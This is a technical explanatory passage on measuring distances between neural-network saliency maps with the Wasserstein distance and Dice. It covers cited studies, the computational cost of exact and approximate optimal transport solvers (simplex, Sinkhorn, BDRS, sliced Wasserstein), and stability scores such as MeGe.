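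Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call the results with networks almost perfect, but if 1 stands for the diagonal of the image, these results correspond to an average move of 12 to 15 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width. The upper baseline of 0.87 is also suspiciously high. Two random points in a square are on average 0.37 diagonals apart, so misplaced importance alone would rarely produce such a value. LIME's maps may have been empty or nearly empty when it tried so few combinations, and the penalty for unequal totals, which the paper's formula includes, would then have raised the distance.

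The researchers also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions pixel by pixel and ignores distance within the image. Its results sometimes conflicted with those of the Wasserstein distance. With networks trained on one formula, the divergence was 1.67 for images with different shapes and 0.30 for images with circles of different brightness. The Wasserstein distances were 0.073 and 0.078, which reversed the order and nearly closed the gap. LIME's errors on the images with different shapes were apparently large at individual pixels but did not extend far.

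The same team later compared 13 saliency methods on images with textured backgrounds in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023), reporting both the earth mover's distance and histogram intersection. It makes sense to report both, because the intersection measures how much of the importance is misplaced and the distance measures how far away it is.

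### Comparing the maps of two networks

*On the effects of emulated quantum layers on CNN performance and explainability* (Rubiños Rodríguez, Ottavianelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare two networks that classify retinal scans. The networks differed only in one layer, which was an ordinary dense layer in one and a simulated quantum circuit in the other. The researchers computed SHAP maps, which divide a network's output among the pixels, on a 64 by 64 grid. They kept only the positive scores, scaled each map to sum to one and found the optimal transport plan over all 4,096 pixels.

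The distances are fractions of the image's width. When the networks were trained on 1,000 scans, their maps for the same image were 0.066 apart on average, or about 4.2 pixels. With 30,000 scans, the distance was 0.045, or about 2.9 pixels. Both values look small compared with the largest possible distance on this scale, 1.39.

Maps of different scans provide a more useful comparison. They were only 0.088 apart on average, or a little under 6 pixels. The retina lies in roughly the same place in every scan, so any two maps that highlight it will be close. Against this baseline, the networks trained on 1,000 scans agree only moderately well, because the distance between their maps is three quarters of the baseline distance. With 30,000 scans it is about half. Rubiños Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the distribution of distances for 1,000 scans overlaps considerably with the baseline.

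The researchers also overlaid the top 2 percent and top 10 percent of pixels from both networks on individual scans. In a scan of a healthy eye, the top 10 percent for the ordinary network trained on 1,000 scans included regions near the image border, far from the retina. An average distance over many images can't reveal this kind of error. The researchers found that at 20 percent or more, the highlighted areas covered so much of the image that their overlap no longer distinguished the networks.

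Wasserstein distances are hard to compare between papers because papers scale them differently. Rubiños Rodríguez and colleagues divide by the width of the image, while *XAI-TRIS* divides by the largest distance between pixels. A distance of 0.045 on the first scale is 0.032 on the second. Distances left in pixels are also hard to compare, because enlarging both maps to twice the width doubles the distance but leaves Dice unchanged.

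### Wasserstein distances that leave out position

Some papers apply the Wasserstein distance to saliency maps without using pixel positions. In *Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation*, Molnár, Szabó and Horváth (2025) studied networks that receive three neighbouring slices of a specimen in place of the red, green and blue channels of a photograph. The network has to outline structures in the middle slice. The slices on either side play the same role, so they should matter equally.

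To test this, the researchers computed the Wasserstein distance between the slices' distributions of pixel saliency scores, ignoring where the pixels were. Networks first trained on colour photographs treated the side slices very differently. On one dataset of brain tissue, the distance was 30.6. It dropped to 0.28 when all three channels started with the weights learned for green, while the Dice score for the outlines barely changed, from 0.936 to 0.935.

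The Wasserstein distance between two maps' distributions of scores is a reasonable test of whether a network gives two slices the same weight, but it can't show whether the maps highlight the same place. Shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change its distribution of scores, so the distance between the original and shuffled maps is 0. The distance between the maps (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) is also 0 because they contain the same three scores, although their centres of importance are on opposite sides. If the Wasserstein distance is calculated over pixel positions instead, it is 1 pixel.

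The unit also differs, because the "distance" here is a difference in saliency score and depends on the saliency method's scale. For the same networks, first trained on photographs, Molnár and colleagues got 30.6 with gradients and 183 with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. *VeriX-Anon* likewise compares the distributions of SHAP values before and after anonymisation, and lists having the result in the same units as those values as an advantage.

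Gide and colleagues define the earth mover's distance between the "histograms" of two maps, but a histogram bin could be either a pixel or a range of scores. If the bins are pixels, the ground distance is a distance in the image. If they are ranges of scores, the result doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image, so a map can highlight the wrong side of the picture and still have a distance of 0 from the correct one.

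## Why is the Wasserstein distance expensive at image scale?

Computing the Wasserstein distance exactly requires finding an optimal transport plan, which has an entry for every pairing of a pixel in one map with a pixel in the other. For two maps of 224 by 224 pixels, the plan has 50,176 rows and 50,176 columns, or about 2.5 billion entries. Dice compares each pixel only with the same pixel in the other map, so a program can compute it in one pass over 50,176 positions, counting the pixels in the first area, in the second and in both.

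A map with *n* pixels needs a transport plan with *n*² entries, so doubling the map's width and height multiplies the number of entries by 16. The last column of the table gives the memory needed to store the ground distances between all pairs of pixels (the "cost table") in single precision, at 4 bytes per number.

| Width in pixels | Pixels, *n* | Entries in the plan, *n*² | Cost table |
|---|---|---|---|
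| 32 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 4 MB |
| 64 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 67 MB |
| 128 | 16,384 | 268 million | 1.1 GB |
| 224 | 50,176 | 2.52 billion | 10 GB |
| 256 | 65,536 | 4.29 billion | 17 GB |
| 512 | 262,144 | 68.7 billion | 275 GB |

The cost table is the same for every pair of maps of a given size, so a program needs to compute it only once. But a general solver keeps the table in memory throughout, and the transport plan takes up memory too. Xu and Ma (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas–Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport*, solved problems with 65,536 points on each side, the number of pixels in a 256 by 256 map. Memory use peaked at about 70 GB, with the table and the plan both stored at 8 bytes per number.

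Pixels with zero importance need no row or column in the transport plan. If each map highlights 500 pixels, the plan has 250,000 entries, fewer than for two full maps of 32 by 32. A Grad-CAM map may have many zeros, but a map of absolute gradients has a positive score at nearly every pixel, so it needs almost the full plan.

For large images, even storing the problem is unrealistic. Travert, Boyaval and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of performance measures for qualifying flood models with satellite observations*, compared simulated floods with a satellite image of 2,644 by 2,312 pixels. A full plan for two maps of that size has about 37 trillion entries, and the cost table would take about 150 terabytes in single precision. They described the exact distance as computationally demanding and used an approximation.

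### How an exact solver finds the cheapest plan

Finding the plan with the lowest total cost is a linear programme. The total cost is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, and each constraint requires some of the unknowns to add up to a fixed number. For two images of 32 by 32 pixels, *Semismooth Newton methods for degenerate polyhedral projection* (2026) lists 1,048,576 unknowns and 2,047 constraints. Each of the plan's 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns gives one constraint, but one of these 2,048 is redundant because both images have the same total.

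For maps with *n* pixels, some optimal transport plan always has at most 2*n* − 1 entries above zero. For a 224 by 224 map, that is 100,351 entries, or about 0.004 percent of the plan's 2.5 billion. Most of the computation goes into finding which entries those are.

*DOTmark* (Schrieber, Schuhmacher and Gottschlich, 2016) describes a classical way to compute the Wasserstein distance, the transportation simplex. It is a version of the network simplex, a standard algorithm for moving goods through a network at the lowest cost. The solver first builds a plan that satisfies the constraints but may not have the lowest cost. It goes through the pixels of the first map and sends as much mass as possible from each to the nearest pixel that still has room, repeating this until no mass is left. It then improves the plan one swap at a time, which usually takes most of the running time.

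The three-pixel maps P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Q = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) are enough to show a swap. Suppose the solver has this plan:

| From | To left | To middle | To right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Its cost is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0. The plan is wasteful because the right pixel sends mass to the middle while the left pixel sends mass all the way to the right. If one unit of the right pixel's mass stayed where it is, the right pixel would send one unit less to the middle. To keep the totals correct, the left pixel would send one unit more to the middle and one unit less to the right. The change in cost per unit is

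$$0-1+1-2=-2$$

The solver continues this swap until one of the shrinking entries reaches zero. Here the entry from right to middle reaches zero after shrinking by 0.1, so the transport cost falls from 1.0 to 0.8, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two maps.

Working out such a loop separately for every unused entry would be slow. The solver therefore computes a number $u_i$ for each pixel of the first map and $v_j$ for each pixel of the second, chosen so that $u_i+v_j$ equals the ground distance for every entry in use. The change in cost per unit for an unused entry is then

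$$r_{ij}=d_{ij}-u_i-v_j$$

In the example, *u* = (0, −1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1, 2), so $r_{ij}$ for the entry from right to right is 0 − 0 − 2 = −2, as before. A plan is optimal if no entry has a negative $r_{ij}$. An entry where $r_{ij}$ is zero can be added to the plan without changing the total cost, which is why these two maps have a second plan with the same cost.

Schrieber and colleagues' solver scans the entries row by row. When it finds a negative value, it finishes that row, picks the most negative value so far and makes the swap. Most searches can therefore end early, but the last must check every pair to confirm that no improvement remains. At 224 by 224 pixels, this final check alone covers 2.5 billion pairs.

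Stopping the transportation simplex before it reaches the optimal plan still gives a valid plan, since every swap preserves the totals. The resulting distance may be too large but never too small. An analyst who limits the number of steps to save time should therefore check whether each run finished.

### How the running time grows

The usual running-time bounds for exact solvers grow roughly with the cube of *n*. In the simplest case, both maps consist of *n* pixels with equal mass, so the solver can match each pixel of the first map with one pixel of the second. The Hungarian algorithm adds one match per round and may have to search all *n*² pairs each time, so *n* rounds take about *n*³ operations. The bounds for unequal masses also contain logarithmic factors.

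Going from 32 to 224 pixels per side multiplies the number of pixels by 49 and the number of pixel pairs by 2,401. A running time that grows with the cube of the number of pixels increases by a factor of about 118,000. A Wasserstein distance that takes 0.1 seconds to compute at 32 by 32 would take 4 minutes at 224 by 224 if the time grew with the number of pairs, and more than 3 hours if it grew with the cube of the number of pixels. Dice would take 49 times as long but still finish in well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

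These are worst-case bounds, so a particular pair of maps may take less time. *A Study of Performance of Optimal Transport* (Dong, Gao et al., 2020) reports that exact methods such as the network simplex could consistently outperform matrix-scaling methods, a common way to approximate the distance, in tests on data that included image pixels. A cubic bound alone is therefore not enough reason to rule out a solver.

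### Why one dimension is easy

On a line, the mass that must cross each border between pixels equals the difference between the two maps' running totals there, so a program can compute the Wasserstein distance by adding up the absolute differences. A row of 224 pixels has 223 borders, which takes a single pass. If the points are not already in order, the program has to sort them first, which is also fast.

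Mass in an image can take many routes from one pixel to another. Even if it could move only along rows and columns, a 224 by 224 map has 99,904 borders between neighbouring pixels, and the solver has to find how much mass crosses each one. The two maps supply only 50,175 independent conditions on these amounts. That leaves 49,729 free choices, one for each point where four pixels meet, because mass can pass such a point on either side. The solver has to make these choices together, since sending mass one way around a point affects the choice at the next. Straight-line distances also allow diagonal moves, which add more possibilities.

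### Published running times

DOTmark, the benchmark that Schrieber and colleagues published in 2016, is still commonly used to time solvers. It has ten classes of ten images each, including random patterns, simple shapes, photographs and microscope images, at five sizes from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512. Comparing every pair of images within each class gives 450 distances per size. At the time, they considered problems with tens of thousands of pixels too large for the classical algorithms, unless a solver also used the geometry of the image. A 224 by 224 saliency map has 50,176 pixels, which is in that range.

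Computing exact distances is now routine at the smaller sizes. *Annealed Sinkhorn with Momentum* (2026) computed them as reference values for all 450 pairs at 64 by 64, using the network simplex from a standard Python library. The experiments allowed up to 10 million steps per pair, and every run finished.

Tests of exact or nearly exact solvers often stop at around 128 by 128 pixels. *An Interior-Point-Inspired algorithm for Linear Programs arising in Discrete Optimal Transport* (2022) mainly covers images up to that size, with partial results at 256 by 256. In *GridOT*, Rauch (2025) also stopped at 128 by 128. He rewrote an existing exact solver for image grids, which considers only a small, changing subset of the pixel pairs, and his version was roughly 2 to 4 times as fast on a desktop with an Intel i7-8700K processor. Since the method was the same, running time evidently depends a lot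 on the software too.

Memory is often the first limit. *HOT* (2024) gave each solver 24 GB and one hour per run, and Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, ran out of memory at 256 by 256 pixels. HOT's own solver uses a smaller formulation of the problem and can handle 512 by 512, but at 1,024 by 1,024 it would need about 144 GB, according to *An efficient second-order cone programming approach for dynamic optimal transport* (2025).

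Xu and Ma published the most recent comparison in October 2026. They ran each solver on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, with a limit of 30 minutes per pair. The table shows their solver, BDRS, and three earlier ones, all of which read the full cost table. Each range spans the average times per pair for three ground distances: straight-line distance, city-block distance (rows plus columns) and the larger of the row and column offsets.

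| Solver | 128 by 128 | 256 by 256 |
|---|---|---|
| BDRS | 2.3 to 5.3 s | 57 to 101 s |
| DROT | 84 to 121 s | Software fault |
| PDOT | 177 to 453 s | Out of memory |
| cuPDLPx | Out of memory | Not run |

Unlike the simplex method, these solvers are all approximate. They approach the optimal plan through many small corrections and stop when the remaining error is below a set tolerance. Xu and Ma also mention an exact solver, a specialised variant of the network simplex, that can handle 512 by 512 images.

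Straight-line distance, the usual choice for saliency maps, was the slowest of the three ground distances for BDRS. Comparing two maps took 0.11 seconds at 32 by 32 pixels, 5.3 seconds at 128 by 128 and 101 seconds at 256 by 256. Between the last two sizes, the number of pixels rose 4-fold and the time rose 19-fold. The time would have risen 16-fold if it grew in proportion to the number of pixel pairs, and 64-fold if it grew with the cube of the number of pixels. For the other two ground distances, it rose about 24-fold or 25-fold. This solver's time therefore grows somewhat faster than the number of pixel pairs, but much more slowly than the cubic bound. *A Truncated Newton Method for Optimal Transport* (2025) found growth no worse than *n*² on images for an approximate solver.

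If the running time of BDRS grows smoothly between the two largest sizes, comparing a pair of 224 by 224 maps would take about a minute on the same hardware. This estimate is rough because DOTmark images are not saliency maps, and maps with many zeros could take much less time.

Many other published times are for the squared straight-line distance, which Schrieber and colleagues, Rauch and *HOT* all used. Squaring gives long moves more weight, so the result is a 2-Wasserstein distance. A fast time for it doesn't necessarily carry over to the 1-Wasserstein distance, because some of the fastest solvers depend on splitting the distance into a row part and a column part, which is possible for the squared distance but not for the plain straight-line distance.

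### How many distances an evaluation needs

One minute is acceptable for a single comparison, but evaluations of saliency methods need thousands. The stability test by Fel and colleagues uses five networks and compares the map from the one that was not trained on the image with the maps from the other four. That gives four distances per image and saliency method, or fewer if the test leaves out pairs in which both networks misclassified the image.

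CIFAR-10, one of the datasets Fel and colleagues used, has 60,000 images. Testing all of them would require up to 240,000 distances per saliency method, or about 67 hours at one second each. For the seven methods they tested, the total would be up to 1.68 million distances, or more than 19 days. They also repeated the test on networks they had deliberately degraded, in three steps by adding noise to the weights and in three steps by training on wrong labels. Including these six degraded versions would bring the total to nearly 12 million distances.

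One second per distance is only a convenient figure. BDRS took 0.11 seconds for 32 by 32 images, the size of those in CIFAR-10, and at that speed 240,000 distances would take a little over 7 hours. At one minute each, that many distances between 224 by 224 maps would take 167 days. Dice would take only 4 minutes, even at a millisecond per pair.

Other designs need even more comparisons. Rubiños Rodríguez and colleagues compared maps of different scans to get a baseline for the distances between two networks. For a single network, 1,000 images give 499,500 pairs of maps. They computed their maps on a 64 by 64 grid, which keeps each transport plan at 16.8 million entries. At 224 by 224, each plan would have 150 times as many.

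The distances don't depend on each other, so several processors can share the work. With 32 processors, the 67 hours would fall to about 2. But each solver needs memory for its own plan, even if the solvers share one cost table. At 224 by 224, 32 full plans in single precision would take about 320 GB.

Whether the distance is the slowest part of an evaluation also depends on the saliency method. For RISE, Fel and colleagues used 4,000 random masks per ImageNet map, so the five maps for one image take 20,000 passes through a network. At 1,000 images per second, those passes take 20 seconds, while four distances at one minute each take 4 minutes. On small images, the maps could take longer than the distances, because four distances at 0.11 seconds each take less than half a second. A plain gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass, so nearly all the computing time would go into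 the distances.

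## How far can the cost be cut, and what is lost?

Dice is least stable on small highlighted areas, where the exact Wasserstein distance is quick to compute, so their problems rarely affect the same maps. If an analyst keeps only the top 100 pixels of each map, the transport plan has 10,000 entries instead of 2.5 billion. Even an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of pixels then takes only about a million steps, which an ordinary processor completes in milliseconds.

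The distance then ignores every score below the cut. That may be an advantage, since a faint background can hold half of a map's mass. But the distance also depends on where the cut is, as Dice does, and stray pixels still affect it. Keeping the original scores of the 100 pixels, instead of giving each the same mass, preserves more information without changing the number of pairs.

### Using fewer pixels

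A Grad-CAM map on a 7 by 7 grid has 49 cells, so comparing two such maps before enlargement involves only 2,401 pairs of cells. Multiplying the resulting distance by 32 converts it from cells to pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Enlargement adds no information, but it blurs the maps, which can make the distance smaller. Suppose one map has a single peak and the other has two equal peaks, in the cells directly to the left and right of the first map's peak. On the grid, all the mass moves one cell, or 32 pixels. After bilinear enlargement the peaks overlap, and the distance is about 21 pixels. If a single peak moves from one cell to another away from the border, both calculations give the same answer.

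The two maps don't need the same grid. Comparing 49 Grad-CAM cells with the 50,176 pixels of a gradient map involves about 2.5 million pairs, a thousandth of the number for two full-resolution maps. But this places all of a cell's importance at its centre, which is more than 20 pixels from the cell's corners.

A program can also reduce the computation without changing the 1-Wasserstein distance by subtracting the mass that both maps share before it calls the solver, since that mass can stay where it is. The transport plan then needs rows only for pixels with a surplus and columns only for those with a deficit. If a highlighted square 50 pixels wide moves one pixel sideways, 50 pixels have a surplus and 50 have a deficit, which gives 2,500 pairs instead of 6.25 million. The reduction is smaller for continuous maps, which rarely have exactly equal values at a pixel. If half the pixels have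 a surplus and half a deficit, the number of pairs falls 4-fold.

Leaving the mass shared by two maps in place does not always give the smallest transport cost for the squared distance. For example, the map (0.5, 0.5, 0) can be turned into (0, 0.5, 0.5) by leaving the middle pixel alone and moving 0.5 by two pixels, for a transport cost of 0.5 × 2² = 2. Moving everything one pixel to the right has a transport cost of only 1. With the ordinary distance, both plans have a transport cost of 1.

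Full maps can also be shrunk, for example from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 cells. Each cell holds the total of a block of 7 by 7 pixels, which cuts the number of pairs 2,401-fold, to about a million. This in effect moves each pixel's importance to the centre of its block, a distance of at most half the block's diagonal, or about 5 pixels. By the triangle inequality, shrinking both maps therefore changes the distance between them by at most about 10 pixels.

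The error is usually much smaller for large areas, but it can be serious for tiny ones. If an isolated pixel moves one pixel sideways, the computed distance is 0 when it stays in its block, which happens six times out of seven, and 7 when it crosses into the next block. An analyst with such small areas doesn't need to shrink the maps. Shrinking also works poorly for speckled gradient maps if the exact pixels matter, because a fine chessboard and its negative both become nearly uniform grey.

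Islam, Li and Ren (2019), in *Learning Where to Look While Tracking Instruments in Robot-assisted Surgery*, trained a network to outline surgical instruments and predict which ones deserve attention, using a loss function that included a Wasserstein distance between predicted and correct attention maps. They halved the width and height of the maps, which cuts the number of pixel pairs 16-fold and introduces an error of at most 1.4 original pixels per map. To save more time, they flattened a whole batch of maps into one vector instead of comparing the images one by one. Positions in such a vector don't correspond to distances within an image, so this can change what the loss measures.

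The network did well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.929 for attention. But Islam and colleagues did not report how long the Wasserstein loss took to compute or how the network performed without it. The maps they treated as correct also came from a formula based on the instruments' movement and change in size, not from recordings of surgeons' gaze.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm

The best-known general method, from Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, changes the problem slightly to make it easier to solve. It adds a term that rewards plans for spreading mass over many entries:

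$$\min_f\ \sum_{i,j}f_{ij}d_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}\log f_{ij}$$

The larger ε is, the more the plan spreads out. The best plan always has the form

$$f_{ij}=a_i\,K_{ij}\,b_j,\qquad K_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/\varepsilon}$$

so the solver only has to find one number $a_i$ for each pixel of the first map and one number $b_j$ for each pixel of the second. It starts with every $b_j$ equal to 1. It then alternates between two steps, the first of which makes the rows add up to the first map and the second of which makes the columns add up to the second:

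$$a_i=\frac{P_i}{\sum_jK_{ij}b_j},\qquad b_j=\frac{Q_j}{\sum_iK_{ij}a_i}$$

Correcting the column totals changes the row totals, but by less each time. For the three-pixel maps P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Q = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and ε = 1, the row totals after one round are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18. After two rounds they are 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11, and after three they match P to within about 0.001.

The finished plan moves mass by an average of 0.85 pixels, compared with an exact distance of 0.80, because it sends a little mass in unnecessary directions, including from right to left. For the same reason, the distance between a map and itself is not zero. With ε = 1, it is 0.35 for P and 0.37 for Q. In a stability test, two identical maps would therefore appear to differ, by an amount that depends on how importance is distributed within them.

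The usual correction subtracts these self-distances. If $W_\varepsilon$ is the average movement under Sinkhorn's plan, the debiased value is

$$W_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12W_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12W_\varepsilon(Q,Q)$$

The corrected distance is zero for identical maps, but the correction can go too far. For P and Q it gives 0.49, which is further from 0.80 than the uncorrected 0.85, because ε is as large as the movement being measured. With ε = 0.1, the uncorrected distance is 0.80 and both self-distances are practically zero. Under the squared distance, the correction is exact for a pure shift of any size, as long as nothing falls off the edge. With the ordinary distance, an analyst who cares about shifts of a few pixels should choose an ε well below the size of those shifts.

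With a small ε, the algorithm needs more rounds, and the numbers $K_{ij}$ can become too small for a computer to store. Double-precision arithmetic turns anything below about $e^{-745}$ into zero. On a 224 by 224 map, this happens to the most distant pairs once ε drops below about 0.42 pixels. Working with logarithms prevents this rounding to zero, but each round takes longer.

#### How fast is it?

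In 2013, Cuturi described the exact problem as prohibitive beyond a few hundred bins and his algorithm as several orders of magnitude faster than the transport solvers of the time. The approximation also did better than classical transport distances on MNIST digits, so some blurring isn't necessarily harmful. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) later proved that the method can approximate transport distances in time near-linear in the size of the cost table, which has one entry for each pair of pixels. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) likewise gives a running time that grows with *n*² log *n*, where *n* is the number of pixels. For 224 by 224 maps, each iteration still goes through 2.5 billion pairs twice.

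This version of Sinkhorn no longer has a clear speed advantage. Xu and Ma ran it on pairs of 128 by 128 pixel images with three values of ε, and it took 12 to 21 seconds per pair. Their own solver, BDRS, was 2.3 to 9.1 times as fast and came much closer to the optimal plan. Sinkhorn ran out of memory on images of 256 by 256 pixels.

Image grids allow a much faster version, which Solomon and colleagues developed. With the squared distance, the kernel splits into a horizontal and a vertical factor:

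$$e^{-(x^2+y^2)/\varepsilon}=e^{-x^2/\varepsilon}\,e^{-y^2/\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying by K then amounts to blurring the map along its columns and then along its rows. At 224 by 224, this takes about 22 million multiplications instead of 2.5 billion, and the program doesn't have to store the cost table. The Manhattan distance (rows plus columns) splits in the same way, but the straight-line distance does not. According to *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018), a grid-based approach made it possible to compute Sinkhorn distances for about 100 million points, but it only works for points on a grid. This restriction doesn't matter for saliency maps, because their pixels lie on a grid.

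The table shows average times that Xu and Ma measured for pairs of 64 by 64 images with the squared distance. They scaled the distances so that the largest was 1, and ε is on that scale. The last column compares how far each result was from satisfying the conditions for an optimal plan.

| Solver | Time per pair | Error relative to BDRS |
|---|---|---|
| Separable Sinkhorn, ε = 0.01 | 0.0036 s | 1,600 |
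| Separable Sinkhorn, ε = 0.001 | 0.025 s | 130 |
| BDRS, grid version | 0.040 s | 1 |
| Sinkhorn with full cost table, ε = 0.01 | 0.23 s | 1,600 |
| BDRS with full cost table | 0.36 s | 1 |

These are not errors in the distance itself, because they include errors in the solver's estimate of a lower bound for the distance. The amount of blur is easier to interpret. On a 224 by 224 map, ε = 0.01 spreads each pixel's mass with a standard deviation of roughly 22 pixels in each direction, and ε = 0.001 with one of about 7 pixels. A standard deviation of about 2 pixels requires ε = 0.0001, at which the separable version failed to return finite numbers for 19 to 37 percent of the pairs at each image size. With the Manhattan distance, it failed for 65 to 90 percent. Xu and Ma ran it without logarithms, and the version with logarithms is slower but safer.

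### Changing the ground distance

With the Manhattan distance, the transport cost of a long move equals the total cost of the one-pixel steps that make it up. Ling and Okada used this to replace the transport plan with the amounts of mass that cross each border between neighbouring pixels. This takes one number for each border and direction of travel, so a 224 by 224 map has about 200,000 unknowns instead of 2.5 billion. The minimum transport cost is the same as with a full plan, and the only information lost is where each pixel's mass ended up.

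The Manhattan distance is longer than the straight-line distance for diagonal moves. Moving a map 10 pixels sideways gives 10 under both, but moving it 7 pixels right and 7 pixels down gives a straight-line distance of 9.9 and a Manhattan distance of 14. In general, the Manhattan version of the Wasserstein distance is between 1 and 1.41 times the straight-line version. Dividing it by 1.27, the average ratio over all directions, leaves an error of at most 21 percent.

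Diagonal steps reduce the error further. If mass can also move to a diagonal neighbour, a step of length 1.41, the number of unknowns doubles to about 400,000, and the result is at most about 8 percent above the straight-line version. This seems a good compromise for saliency maps, since it does not blur the maps or depend on a random choice.

Pele and Werman instead capped the ground distance. All moves longer than the cap count as the same distance, so the solver can send them through a single extra node and needs separate entries only for pairs of pixels within the cap. On a 224 by 224 map, a cap of 20 pixels leaves about 59 million entries, or 2.3 percent of the full number, while a cap of 100 pixels leaves about 40 percent. The result is exact for the capped distance, but not for the ordinary one. Gide and colleagues used Pele and Werman's software, with a capped distance, to score predictions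 of human gaze.

### Sliced Wasserstein

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares two maps along many lines because the distance is easy to compute on a line. The program picks a direction, projects every pixel's position onto a line in that direction, and adds up the differences between the two maps' running totals. It repeats this for other directions and averages the results. The order of the pixels along each line depends only on the direction, so a program that compares many maps can sort the pixels once per direction and reuse the order. After sorting, computing the running totals for 224 by 224 maps in 50 directions takes about 2.5 million steps per map.

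The average comes out smaller than the Wasserstein distance. If a map moves by *t* pixels, a line at an angle θ to the movement registers only *t*|cos θ|. The average of |cos θ| over all directions is 2/π, so a pure shift of 10 pixels gives a sliced distance of 6.4. Multiplying by π/2 corrects this. (The second-order version averages squared distances and takes the square root, and its factor for a pure shift is 0.71.)

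After the correction, the sliced distance is exact when one map is a shifted copy of the other. It is never larger than the true distance, but it can be much smaller. For example, if one map has two equal spots 100 pixels to the left and right of the centre, and the other has them 100 pixels above and below it, all the mass has to move 141 pixels. The corrected sliced distance is 83, because the spots of the two maps coincide when projected onto a diagonal line.

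Random directions add noise. For a pure shift, 1,000 random directions give a standard error of 1.5 percent, and 50 give about 7 percent. Evenly spaced directions are much more accurate. Ten are enough to measure any pure shift to within 1 percent, although more complicated maps may need more directions.

#### The flood maps

Travert and colleagues approximated the Wasserstein distance between flood maps with a sliced distance that used 1,000 random projections. It took 2.38 seconds for a pair of maps with 6.1 million pixels each, compared with 0.09 seconds for scores that count matching pixels, such as Dice. They also tested whether each measure gives a worse score as a flood map is shifted further from its original position, by one to three pixels in three directions. The sliced distance failed this test, which is surprising because it measures how far mass has to move. It passed the tests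 with rotated maps and with noise.

Travert and colleagues think the random projections were the likely cause of the failure. Sampling noise alone seems unlikely to explain it, because with 1,000 directions the noise for a pure shift is about 1 percent, and even the two most similar shifts in the test differed in length by 6 percent. Another possible cause is their formula, in which each random projection has one weight per pixel and so combines pixel values instead of projecting pixel positions onto a line. If their program worked that way, it did not measure distance across the map. The failure would then not be evidence against sliced Wasserstein, and the 2.38 seconds would not be a reliable guide to its speed.

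### Is exact computation at 224 by 224 now routine?

Solvers have improved a lot, but the fastest ones don't use the straight-line distance. Rauch's exact solver, for example, works only with the squared distance. He also added 1 to every pixel value in his tests, because the older solver in his comparison can't handle zeros. His timings therefore don't cover maps with large empty areas, which are common with Grad-CAM.

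BDRS gets close to the exact answer by a route that resembles Sinkhorn's. It also rescales rows and columns in turn, but each round starts from the previous plan instead of from the fixed kernel K. Xu and Ma show that after *k* rounds the plan has the form

$$f_{ij}=a_i\,e^{-k\,d_{ij}/\eta}\,b_j$$

where η is a fixed step size. This is a Sinkhorn-type plan with ε = η/*k*, so the blur fades as the solver runs. It also means that the program can store the plan as two lists of numbers and a counter.

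The grid version of BDRS handles the squared and Manhattan distances. With the squared distance, it took an average of 89 seconds per pair at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It was 12 to 14 times as fast as HOT for maps from 128 by 128 to 512 by 512. The published code only accepts square grids whose width is a power of two, so an analyst would have to pad a 224 by 224 map with zeros to 256 by 256. Each padded pair would take roughly 2 seconds if the running time grows smoothly between the published sizes.

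That speed depends on a loose stopping rule. BDRS computes a lower bound for the distance and stops when its plan's totals nearly match the maps and the plan's cost is within 0.0001 of that bound, as a fraction of the largest ground distance. At 256 by 256, the allowed gap is about 0.04 pixels for the straight-line distance, but 13 square pixels for the squared distance. Two maps with a true 2-Wasserstein distance of 1 pixel could therefore be measured as nearly 4 pixels apart, which is too inaccurate for a stability test in which most maps barely change. A tolerance of 0.000001 fixes this, but at 64 by 64 it increased the time from 0.040 to 0.36 seconds.

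Nobody has proved that BDRS always converges, and Xu and Ma cite a small constructed problem on which it never does when started from a particular plan. In their tests with the looser tolerance, though, the grid version finished all 450 pairs at every size. The solver checks its answer against the lower bound, so a failure would normally show up as a run that hits its limit rather than as a plausible but wrong distance.

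Other recent solvers make similar compromises. M3S, a coarse-to-fine version of Sinkhorn, was 8 times as fast at 256 by 256 as the version of BDRS that recomputes distances instead of storing them. But it failed on 80 of the 450 pairs. *A Truncated Newton Method for Optimal Transport* reports solving a problem with about a million points, the number of pixels in a 1,000 by 1,000 image, but the solution is approximate and has some of Sinkhorn's blur.

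For the straight-line distance, computation at 224 by 224 is therefore feasible but not routine. At about a minute per pair on a data-centre graphics processor, a few hundred comparisons are practical, but a full evaluation may not be. A stability test on 60,000 images requires 240,000 distances, which would take five or six days even at 2 seconds each. On a 64 by 64 grid, at 0.040 seconds each, they would take less than three hours.

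## How do the two distances compare with others in tests on saliency maps?

Fel and colleagues compared Dice and the Wasserstein distance with four other measures because they needed a distance for two new scores, MeGe and ReCo. Both scores are based on their stability test with five networks. The test compares only maps of the same image, since maps of different images can be far apart just because the same feature, such as the dark fur around a panda's eyes, is in a different place.

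MeGe, or mean generalizability, measures how little a map changes when the network has not seen the image in training. If $\bar\delta$ is the average distance over all pairs in which both networks classify the image correctly, then

$$\text{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\bar\delta}$$

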